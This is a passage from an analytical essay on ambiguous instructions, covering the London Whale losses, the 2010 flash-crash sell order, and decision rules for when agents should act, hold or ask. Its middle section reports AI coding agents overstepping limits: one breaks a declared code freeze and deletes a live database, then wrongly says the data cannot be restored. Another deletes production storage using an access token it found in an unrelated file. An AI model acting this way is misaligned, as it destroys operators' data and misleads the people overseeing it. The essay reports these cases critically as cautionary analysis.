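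It is unclear who approved the fourth scenario. Drew first told the investigators she had never seen the table. In a second interview, after they showed her the email, she conceded that she had received the table attached to a later message but said she hadn't focused on it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no document recording her approval, though it states elsewhere that the traders had permission to reduce the assets opportunistically. Iksil said the traders simply began to pursue the fourth scenario.

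They then added positions. On 26 January Iksil presented a plan, under the heading "the trades that make sense", to sell much more protection on financially sound companies and keep buying it on weaker ones, using the premiums from the new sales to help pay for the purchases. The new positions would gain value if the market kept rising, and the traders expected them to offset the old ones in the calculation of risk-weighted assets. Two of the bank's experts later told the investigators that offsetting can work, but that the contracts normally have to match, which these did not. Neither Drew nor Goldman could explain to the investigators exactly what the presentation proposed. A group of senior managers in London apparently approved it, again without a formal record.

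The plan was also not obviously cheaper than selling. Iksil warned in his presentation that the plan could lose another $500 million if things went badly, nearly as much as unwinding a third of the portfolio would cost.

Four days later Iksil emailed Martin-Artajo that the positions were becoming "scary" in size, that the only course he could see was to "let the book simply die", and that he needed to know what to do. The investigators found no written reply. Martin-Artajo may have answered aloud, since Iksil recalled an instruction from him to stop losing money, but that instruction, like the original order, specified a result without a method. Iksil kept trading. The traders added $40 billion of positions in March, and by the end of the month the portfolio had reached $157 billion, three times its size in December. Other traders noticed someone moving the market and called him the London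 Whale.

On 23 March, Drew ordered the traders to stop. The portfolio had reported losses of $719 million by the end of that month and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The year-end figure was about twelve times the $516 million estimate that had deterred the office from unwinding, though that estimate covered only a third of the portfolio. At the same rate, unwinding all of it would have cost about $1.5 billion, and possibly more if buyers had noticed that the bank was desperate to sell.

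### How much of the loss came from the wording

Accounts of the order differ. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) write in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, a Yale case study, that Dimon and Braunstein told the office to make the portfolio smaller. If so, the traders disobeyed when they tripled its size. In the Senate investigators' more detailed account, the two executives ordered a cut in risk-weighted assets, and the office chose to make it in that portfolio. Dimon's testimony falls between the two. He said the bank had asked for a reduction in risk-weighted assets "and associated risk", and that the office could have simply reduced its positions.

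The order probably left the method open in December, when nobody had ruled out offsetting trades. The traders' reading is harder to defend by late January, because the office had just told its regulator that it expected the portfolio to shrink. The strategy also missed its own goal, since risk-weighted assets rose too. An agent that chooses an indirect method for "reduce exposure", such as a hedge, can avoid this mistake by checking the quantity it was asked to reduce after each step and stopping if it rises.

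The conflicting goals did at least as much damage as the lack of a specified method. The traders had to simultaneously reduce risk-weighted assets, avoid losses and keep the chance of profiting from bankruptcies. Selling positions would have met the first goal but failed the other two. The bank's internal task force criticised managers for setting "competing and inconsistent priorities" without working out how the traders could meet them together. Someone had to say which goals took priority and how much money the bank was prepared to lose, and a clearer verb in the instructions would not have settled either question.

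Pay may have made the traders less willing to take that loss. The pay of Martin-Artajo and his superior, Achilles Macris, had broadly followed the portfolio's profits, while Iksil's had not. The task force found little direct evidence of what any of them thought about their pay when they made their decisions. It still concluded that managers should have told them they would be properly paid for reducing the portfolio even if the bank lost money doing it, though nobody seems to have done so.

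The office also breached the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. At the end of January it adopted a new model for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a short period, and the figure fell by half overnight. The bank later found errors in the model and withdrew it. In February another measure showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and staff in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". This weakens the case for blaming the order's wording. Dimon could have added "and don't let the portfolio grow", which would have ruled out what the traders did, but people who had repeatedly breached risk limits might have ignored that too.

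The traders also hid losses by valuing their positions at the most favourable prices they could justify. As of 16 March, they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but prices in the middle of the market range would have given $593 million. Hiding the losses let the traders continue for longer with a strategy they had already adopted in January. An executive who leaves the method open relies on reports to find out whether it is working. At a meeting with Dimon on 29 February, the office's managers discussed reducing risk-weighted assets but did not tell him that they were doing it by enlarging the portfolio.

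The vague order left room for a mistake that the conflicting goals made attractive. The ignored limits and false prices then turned a loss of hundreds of millions into one of billions. An order that specified a method would have been most useful in the first weeks of January, when the traders were still pricing an ordinary sale and had not yet decided they couldn't afford it.

### An exact order on 6 May 2010

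The sell order that preceded the "flash crash" had none of this vagueness. A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling it offsets losses on shares. The US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), didn't name the company in their findings, which are listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed.

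The company gave the job to a program. According to the edited summary of the findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the program's target was to sell at 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program began selling at 2:32 p.m. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed shares down, and the value of waiting offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Between 2:41 and 2:45, the contract's price fell by more than 5 per cent. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover.

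The program finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using a mixture of manual trading and several programs that factored in price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours. The earlier sale was presumably slower mostly because of the price and time conditions, though the market was also calmer.

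Tying the rate of selling to trading volume is cautious in a normal market. When few people are trading, the program sells little, so it doesn't overwhelm the buyers. The rule is based on the assumption that more trading means more people willing to buy. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program's target for the next minute is 1,800 contracts, and the target rises to 5,400 if 60,000 change hands.

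That assumption failed on 6 May. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they began to sell, often to one another. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 9 per cent, those trades alone would have justified selling another 2,400 contracts, twelve times what the firms had added.

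The program's own sales also added to the volume it was measuring. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *k* trades over the following minute, counting the original sale and any resales. The rule then allows it to sell a further 0.09 × *k* contracts. If *k* is 3, that is 0.27 of a contract, which leads to a smaller extra sale in the next minute, and so on, for a total increase of about 37 per cent. The sales would grow without limit only if *k* were above 11, because 11 × 0.09 is about 1. This calculation is simplified, but it suggests that the program's own sales could not have sped it up as much as they did without other people's frantic trading.

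The rule's main weakness was visible before the sale began. At 9 per cent of volume, the program would finish once the market had traded about 833,000 contracts, however long that took. If the roughly 5.7 million contracts traded on 6 May had been spread evenly over the main trading session, the sale would have lasted about an hour. The order therefore allowed a pace several times faster than the company's previous sale even without a panic, and it set no limit on the pace during a panic.

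It also had no condition for stopping. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, after the worst had passed and while prices were rising rapidly. A person watching the screen would very likely have paused, either to see what was happening or because any reason for hurrying had gone. The order did not mention price, so a fall of 5 per cent in a few minutes did not affect what the program did.

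This failure differs from the one at JPMorgan because "9 per cent of the previous minute's volume" is clear, and an agent looking for vague words would have found none. The exact percentage may have hidden the gap by making the order look complete. An AI agent given the same order could work out how long the sale would take at today's volume and at three times that volume. If it had records of an earlier sale that took five hours, and found that this one could finish in 20 minutes, it would have good reason to cap its rate and tell the manager before going further.

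### The dispute over the cause

Researchers still disagree about how much of the crash this order caused. Waddell & Reed made the simplest objection in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The company pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were about 1 per cent of the day's trading, and said the market normally absorbed sales of that size easily.

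The program's sales should be compared with those made from 2:32 to 2:45, though, not with a whole day's. In that time, "fundamental" sellers, meaning those who wanted to change their holdings for longer than a few minutes, sold a little over 80,000 contracts net. The program sold 35,000 of these, or over two-fifths. Fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000, so without the program, buying and selling would have been roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same. They might not have, since some of them were probably selling because the price was falling.

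The middlemen couldn't absorb the selling for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade over four days, with the accounts identified. The firms that bought and sold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of the program's order. The high-frequency traders among them didn't change their behaviour when prices fell. This supports the view that pace mattered, because the 75,000 contracts had to reach longer-term buyers, who needed time to notice the low prices and decide to act. But the study doesn't independently confirm the official account, which drew on an early version of it.

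Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far a sale of this size should lower prices. They used a formula based on about 400,000 earlier orders in individual shares and adjusted for how quickly business moves in each market. It predicts a fall of 0.61 per cent, but the actual fall was 5.12 per cent, more than eight times as large. The formula ignores the speed of a sale and the fragility of the market, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusually rapid selling may have magnified the effect. If they are right, most of the fall came from how the company sold rather than how much. But the same gap would appear if something unrelated to the order caused most of the fall, and the formula can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

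In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a paper with the same title as Kirilenko's, examined the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. Their results fit the official explanation that a large sale was carried out in a disruptive way in an already volatile market.

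They warn that nobody can rerun the day to test that conclusion, and that nobody outside the trading firms knows what their programs were designed to do. Aldrich and his co-authors also found that reports of some share trades reached the market later and later as the crash began, and that prices recovered soon after the late reports started to carry a label. The delays may have frightened traders into withdrawing, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays.

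The basic facts about the program's orders were disputed for a time. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never submitted orders that would trade immediately. That would make it an unlikely cause of a collapse. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later showed that half of the sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. The official figures fit a mixture of the two. In the three minutes from 2:41, high-frequency traders' nearly 140,000 contracts were about a third of all trading, so the program's target of 9 per cent of the total would have been roughly 38,000. The program had sold fewer than that since it started, so it evidently fell behind its target during the steepest part of the decline and caught up later.

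In their published study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, the two economists point to a breakdown in arbitrage. Normally, when E-minis become cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrageurs buy the contracts and sell the shares, which spreads the pressure of a large sale across several markets. If that link fails, the seller depends on whoever is buying in one market, which the economists found can be extremely costly.

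On balance, this evidence suggests that the order contributed to the crash but was not enough to cause it by itself. The same program might have done little harm on a quiet morning, but the company couldn't know at 2:32 what the market would be like at 2:45, which is a reason to include a price limit. Whatever the order's effect on the market, it hurt the company, which sold thousands of contracts near the lowest prices of the day.

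### AI agents that deleted data

Most of the well-known accidents with AI agents involve deleted data, partly because people notice deletions. If an agent sold shares at the wrong pace, the owner might blame the market for the somewhat larger loss. The published cases therefore can't show how often agents misjudge timing or manner, but they can show whether an unclear instruction caused a serious accident. In most of the cases below, an unclear instruction was not the cause.

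In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. In a series of public posts he described how the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent breached an instruction that was already as clear about timing and manner as he could make it, so better wording would not have prevented the deletion.

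The breach was much more harmful than it had to be because the platform let the agent write directly to the live database while working on the code, and the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. An operator who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

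The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer, to move the files from one folder into a new one. By Gupta's analysis, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file took the name of the missing folder and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

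Gupta's request left the manner open. The agent could have copied the files, checked the copies and then removed the originals, or moved the files one at a time. Either method would have been acceptable if the folder had existed, so the cause was the agent's mistaken belief that it did. The choice of method still mattered, because copying first would have left the originals intact despite that mistake. When an instruction allows several methods, an agent does well to choose one that limits the harm from its own mistakes.

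The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, involved a factual mistake and excessive permissions. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account in April 2026. A coding agent, running in the editor Cursor on a Claude model, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. When it had a problem with its login credentials, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It did this with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

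Nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone had asked for a deletion. An engineer would have known to deal with the credential problem by finding the right credentials or asking for them, even though the task arguably left the method open. The agent assumed that its command would affect only the test environment, and didn't check. The token should not have allowed the deletion. Crane's company had created it to manage web addresses, but anyone who held it could also delete storage. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they were deleted too, although Railway later recovered the data.

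The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and many news reports treated this as a confession. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain a disaster will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. The record of commands is better evidence, and it is enough to establish that the agent had the wrong target and a broader permission than it needed.

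Suppose someone asks an agent to renumber the pages of a set of notes, and the agent deletes some of the notes in the process. The request leaves the manner open, since the agent can change the numbers in place or build a new version and discard the old one. Either way, the user would expect the notes to still be there afterwards, just as Searle's customer expects a steak that isn't encased in concrete. The user could add "and don't delete my notes", but would have to think of it first, along with everything else that renumbering shouldn't do. The agent can more easily prevent this by keeping the old version until the user has seen the new one.

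## Choosing between acting, holding and asking

To choose between acting, holding and asking, an agent has to weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against the harm of misreading the instruction. Keeping the old notes until the user has seen the new ones takes only a little disk space, but most precautions have bigger drawbacks. A payments service that refuses new payments turns customers away, and a question interrupts the operator and takes time to answer.

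### The expected-loss rule

Decision theory offers a way to put them on one scale. For each option, the agent goes through the readings it considers possible and estimates what the operator would lose if that reading were right. It multiplies each loss by the probability of the reading, adds up the results, and adds the cost of any interruption. It then takes the option with the lowest total:

Total(*a*) = Σ P(*r*) × [L(*a*, *r*) + D(*a*, *r*)] + C(*a*)

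Here *a* is an option, *r* is a reading, and Σ sums over all readings. P(*r*) is the probability that the operator meant *r*, which the agent infers from the wording, the situation and the operator's habits. L is the loss from the action, D is the loss from any delay, and C is the loss from interrupting the operator. The losses can be in any shared unit, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the options.

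Suppose customers have complained about odd charges during a busy morning, and the operator of the payments service writes "shut it down". The agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the operator means now and a 0.7 probability that they mean tonight, after current work finishes. Using invented figures, an abrupt stop loses 40 if the operator meant tonight, mostly because staff must trace and repair payments that failed halfway. Waiting loses 100 if the operator meant now, because the fault continues all day. The agent could also refuse new payments while current ones finish. This holding step loses 10 if the operator meant now, since some faulty payments still go through, and 8 if the operator meant tonight, since customers have to pay another way.

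| Option | Loss if "now" is right (0.3) | Loss if "tonight" is right (0.7) | Cost of asking | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Wait until tonight | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Hold all day | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Ask, reply in ten minutes | 15 | 0 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Hold and ask, reply in ten minutes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Ask, no reply all day | 100 | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Hold and ask, no reply all day | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10.6 |

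If the agent could only stop at once or wait, it should stop at once, even though the operator probably didn't mean that. The holding step is slightly wrong on either reading but never badly wrong, and its expected loss is less than a third of that of either alternative.

If the operator replies within ten minutes, asking does better still, and holding while asking does best. If no reply comes all day, asking without holding is the worst choice in the table, because the service keeps running with its fault. Holding alone is then best, and also asking adds only the 2 for the question.

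The agent usually won't know whether the operator will reply. If the operator will answer either within ten minutes or not at all that day, holding and asking is better than holding silently when the chance of a reply is above 27 per cent. That chance must be above 92 per cent for asking with the service still running to be better than holding. So the agent should normally refuse new payments before it writes its question.

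An abrupt stop makes sense only if the agent is fairly sure the operator meant "now". If *p* is the probability that the operator meant "now", stopping abruptly loses 40 × (1 − *p*) on average, and holding loses 10*p* + 8 × (1 − *p*), or 8 + 2*p*. Stopping abruptly is therefore better than holding only when *p* is above 32/42, or about 0.76. Waiting is better than holding only when *p* is below about 0.08. If the operator would reply in ten minutes, holding and asking is the best option for any *p* between about 0.07 and 0.90.

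### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) makes the same comparison. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from the text of a message the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

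Horvitz first compared acting with doing nothing. The expected value of each changes in a straight line as the probability rises, and the lines cross at a threshold. In terms of losses, the threshold is:

*p*\* = loss from an unwanted action ÷ (loss from an unwanted action + loss from failing to act when the user wanted it)

This gives 40 ÷ (40 + 100), or about 0.29, for the choice between stopping the payments service now and waiting. The agent's 0.3 is barely above that, so the first two totals in the table are close.

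Asking adds a third line to the graph. It is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wants, so it is the best choice between two thresholds. Inaction is best below the lower threshold, and action is best above the upper one. In the payments case, holding is the middle option, between 0.08 and 0.76.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. Inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold falls. LookOut also let users set the thresholds by hand. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does so is implicitly judging the losses involved. By the formula, an operator who tells an agent to delete data only when it is 99 per cent sure is treating a wrong deletion as 99 times as bad as wrongly leaving the data in place.

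LookOut had a kind of holding step. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended as a general principle that uncertain software prefer "doing less" but do it correctly.

If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut withdrew after a while, waiting longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. Withdrawing was safe because the user could still open the calendar. An agent that withdrew in the same way from a faulty payments service would leave the fault unfixed all day.

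### What a question is worth

A question is valuable if the answer could lead the agent to a better action. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. The agent compares the best result it can expect now with the best it can expect after hearing the answer, and asks only if the difference outweighs the burden of asking.

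If the agent could only stop the payments service at once or wait, a free and instant answer would cut its expected loss from 28 to 0. With the holding step available, the same answer would cut the expected loss by only 8.6. A good holding step therefore makes the question less urgent, though still worth asking in this case.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) says that a question has no such value when the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or how good its possible actions are. Authorisation matters because an agent may be certain that the operator wants some old servers deleted and still need permission to delete them.

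Another approach is to ask the question whose answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. Information theorists measure that reduction in bits, and some developers use it as a training reward, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. But this approach ignores how much the answer matters. Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of two identical servers to stop first, and the order makes no difference to anyone. With even odds, the answer provides one bit. The answer to "now or tonight?" provides only 0.88 bits, because the odds are 30 to 70. An agent that chose questions by information alone would therefore ask about the servers.

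Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They add that people often correct an assistant without being asked, so acting can produce information too. Their assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a question and the user's correction of an action, and compares the two. In a question-answering test with simulated users, giving them the chance to correct answers led REVOIR to ask less and to need fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. On a set of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained for those tasks satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

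Easy corrections would change the payments case as well. If the operator noticed and reversed an unwanted stop within minutes, cutting the loss from 40 to 4, stopping at once would have an expected loss of 2.8, which is better than holding and asking. But reversing the stop would not repair payments that had already failed halfway, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does little harm before the user corrects it. An agent should therefore lower its estimate of the loss only by the damage that a correction would undo.

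Dong and colleagues tested their rule on several tasks, including a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. In 18 of 20 conditions across the tasks, the rule matched or beat the best alternative, even though the alternatives had been tuned for each condition. Fixed confidence thresholds did well only with the right setting. In one series, the best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty for asking a question was low and 0.5 when it was ten times as large.

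In that series, the rule scored −0.96 when the penalty for asking was highest, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule would do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

Dong and colleagues also gave every question the same penalty, which is convenient but unrealistic. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) add one penalty for questions that are hard to read and another for questions that aren't worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Two annotators then compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher calculated penalty more tiring 75 per cent of the time. The number of words in the questions made little difference.

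The timing of an interruption also matters, according to earlier research that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews. A question might carry a penalty of 2 if the operator is already dealing with the complaints, but 20 if it wakes the operator at three in the morning. With a penalty of 20, holding and asking would total 21.3 even if the operator replied promptly, so the agent should refuse new payments and wait until morning to ask.

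### Keeping options open

Holding steps also keep later choices open, an advantage that is easy to miss when comparing actions one at a time. An agent that refuses new payments can still stop the service or resume it an hour later, when it may know more. Economists studied this kind of advantage in the 1970s by looking at land development. An owner can build on land now or later, but can't restore it afterwards, and doesn't yet know how much the untouched land will be worth.

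Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the value of keeping the option open as:

Option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

E stands for the expected, or average, value. The first term is what the owner can expect from waiting to learn what each choice is worth and then taking the better one. The second is what the owner can expect from settling the later choice in advance, using only averages. The first can't be smaller than the second. Fisher shows that this quantity is the same as the value of postponing an investment in business economics, and that it depends on the owner learning something by waiting and still being free to act on it.

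Suppose "shut it down" refers to an old version of the payments service, and the agent is 98 per cent sure that the operator wants the servers deleted. Keeping them costs 1 a day in fees, and deleting them by mistake would lose 200. Deleting now has an expected loss of 0.02 × 200, or 4. Stopping the servers but keeping them for a day while the operator confirms has an expected cost of 0.98 × 1, or 0.98. The agent should therefore wait if it expects to hear within four days. If it can never find out, waiting only adds fees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that can't be resolved.

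Waiting can also do damage. In the OECD's example, governments that postpone climate policy may avoid wasting money they can't recover, but warming continues in the meantime and some of its effects are irreversible too. Similarly, a holding step can fail to stop the harm. If an intruder is copying card numbers from the payments servers, refusing new payments leaves the intruder connected. Holding might then lose 100 if the operator meant "now", just as waiting does, and its expected loss would be 35.6, which is worse than stopping at once or waiting.

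In other cases, holding causes the harm. Suppose salaries are due to go out in the next few minutes, and refusing them would add a loss of 60 if the operator meant tonight. Stopping abruptly would also block the salaries, so its expected loss rises from 28 to 70. The expected loss from holding rises from 8.6 to 50.6, while the expected loss from waiting stays at 30. The agent should leave the service running and ask, which still totals 6.5 if the operator answers in ten minutes.

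Some actions can't be partly done. An email to all customers, for example, is either sent or not. If the agent also has no time to ask, for example because a buyer's offer for a block of shares lapses in one minute, it can only act or hold, and Horvitz's single threshold applies.

### When the numbers are guesses

These numbers are estimates. Nobody knows that an unwanted stop would lose 40 rather than 25, and a total of 8.6 can look more precise than it is. Such errors often matter less than they seem to, because the same option still ranks best. In the payments case, the holding step beats both stopping at once and waiting at any probability from 0.08 to 0.76 that the operator meant "now". At 0.3, the losses from holding would have to more than triple before either alternative did as well. An agent can check this by changing each number in turn and seeing whether the ranking changes.

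The totals for stopping at once and for waiting were close, at 28 and 30, so a small error in either loss estimate could reverse their order. The choice may still matter, because the true totals could be far apart if the estimates are poor.

Some evidence also suggests that calculating with poor estimates can be worse than not calculating. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Dong's method that compared the estimated information from a question with a threshold. It didn't reduce the burden on users, and agents completed slightly less of their tasks than when they asked freely. In a follow-up with three GPT models and the same limit on questions, agents using the method chose questions that a judge rated as less valuable, and they gained less from asking. These experiments didn't test the full rule, because the method measured information rather than the effect on the final action, but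 the full rule needs even more estimates.

One alternative, minimax regret, doesn't require probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging each option by its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best option if a given reading is right. The resulting rule, which Manski explains in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, is to choose the option whose largest regret across the readings is smallest.

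In the payments case, the best option on each reading has zero loss, so each option's regret equals its loss. The largest regret is 40 for stopping at once, 100 for waiting and 10 for holding. With a prompt reply, it is 17 for asking alone and 4 for holding while asking. Minimax regret therefore leads to the same choices as the expected-loss rule, whatever the probability of "now".

Savage preferred regret to the older rule of minimising the largest loss, which he called "ultra-pessimistic". Suppose that, if the operator meant now, the fault has already done 500 of damage that the agent cannot undo. The largest losses become 500 for stopping at once, 510 for holding and 600 for waiting. Under the older rule, the agent would stop abruptly, even though it might lose 40 by doing so on the likelier reading. Minimising the largest regret still favours holding, because regret excludes the unavoidable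 500.

However, Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret in 1954 because an option that nobody would choose can change the decision between two others. Suppose an abrupt stop lost only 20 if the operator meant tonight, and holding lost 15 if the operator meant now. The largest regret would be 20 for stopping and 15 for holding, so the agent would hold. If waiting then became impossible, the smallest possible loss on the "tonight" reading would rise from 0 to 8. The largest regret for stopping would fall to 12, and the agent would stop the service instead, even though it would never have chosen to wait, which had a regret of 100. This is awkward for an AI agent because its list of options may depend on what it happens to think of.

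Minimax regret also ignores evidence about which reading is more likely. If the operator writes "shut it down, now, we're being robbed", the probability that they want an immediate shutdown might be 0.99. Stopping at once would then have an expected loss of 0.4, compared with nearly 10 for holding, but minimax regret would still favour holding. An agent should use the rule only when it has no sensible basis for a probability.

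### Overconfident agents

Guesses that are equally likely to be too high or too low do less damage than guesses that always err in the same direction. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models, since replaced by newer ones, each estimated whether code changes made by the same model would work. On 100 difficult programming tasks, agents using GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 per cent success rate for the finished changes, but the actual rate was 35 per cent. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77 and 22 per cent.

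If agents are equally overconfident about what operators mean, the rule will lead them to act too often. Suppose nobody is available to answer, and an agent is 90 per cent sure that the operator meant "now", when agents in that position are right only 60 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 4 for an abrupt stop and 9.8 for holding, so it stops the service. The true expected losses are 16 and 9.2. Overconfident agents also ask fewer questions, because an agent that is certain of the answer sees no value in asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they spent more effort on reasoning, though the researchers suggest that the extra effort went into improving the answer.

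The simplest way to adjust an agent's confidence is to use its past results. If operators have corrected the agent in 20 of the 50 cases in which it was 90 per cent sure, it should treat 90 per cent as 60. When Kaddour and colleagues applied an adjustment of this kind to GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate almost disappeared. But the adjustment doesn't make an agent better at telling which changes will work. The models' estimates distinguished changes that worked from those that didn't only slightly better than chance, so an adjusted agent would often give nearly the same figure for both.

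Asking the agent to look for faults may help more. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to find bugs instead of checking whether a change was correct, the share of failing changes that it rated at least 70 per cent likely to work fell from 72 to 45 per cent. For two of the three models, confidence fell more for failing changes than for working ones, though the differences could have been due to chance. An agent might similarly look for evidence for the other reading of an instruction before it stops a service.

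Training can also narrow the gap between an agent's confidence and its results. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent learned from whether its attempts at simulated household tasks succeeded in the end, and the average gap fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but was worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

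These two studies concern confidence in completing a task, which is different from confidence about what the operator wants. An agent may know exactly which servers to stop but doubt that its command will work, or the reverse. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report the two separately and ask for clarification when doubt about the request passed a fixed level. The agents were tested on household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Their combined score for asking when needed and only when needed was 73 per cent higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence figure. In the expected-loss rule, doubt about the request belongs in the probabilities of the readings, and doubt about the command belongs in the losses.

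### Rare catastrophes and fixed rules

Very unlikely readings can dominate the calculation. Suppose the agent sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the operator has discovered an intruder who is about to empty customers' accounts. If so, anything but an immediate stop would lose 100,000. This adds about 100 to the total for every other option, so the agent stops the service without any evidence of an intruder. It might then think of a one-in-a-thousand chance that an abrupt stop will corrupt the payment records and lose 200,000, and reverse its decision. The outcome depends on which disasters the agent has imagined and on whether it sets a tiny probability at 0.001 or 0.002. Minimax regret makes this worse because it gives the least likely reading as much weight as the most likely.

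The agent should take a possible disaster seriously only if something in the logs or messages points to it, such as an unexplained login from abroad that suggests an intruder. This test is better than ignoring every reading of an instruction below a certain probability, because an agent that handles a thousand instructions a day would meet a one-in-a-thousand case about once a day.

For irreversible actions, the operator can replace the calculation with a fixed rule, such as never deleting data without confirmation. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimates, and the operator can enforce it through permissions. Such permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But the rule also delays correct deletions. In the server example, an agent that is rightly 99.9 per cent sure would lose 0.2 on average by deleting at once and about 1 by waiting a day. Over 250 such deletions,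 the rule causes a net loss of about 200, as much as one mistaken deletion. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure but right only 98 per cent of the time, however, the rule saves about 3 per deletion. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how far the operator trusts the agent's confidence.

Fixed rules are also wrong in some emergencies. Cancelling a stolen access key is irreversible, but waiting until morning for permission lets the thief use it all night. An operator can list some of these exceptions in advance, but probably not all of them.

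A limit on questions is another fixed rule, and it can conflict with the first. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of one to three questions per task reduced the burden on simulated customers by 36 to 73 per cent, but kept only 49 to 80 per cent of what agents gained from asking. They didn't count mandatory confirmations towards the limit. An operator who sets a limit should also exempt these confirmations, or the agent may use up its questions on details and have none left when it is about to delete something.

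### Selling part first

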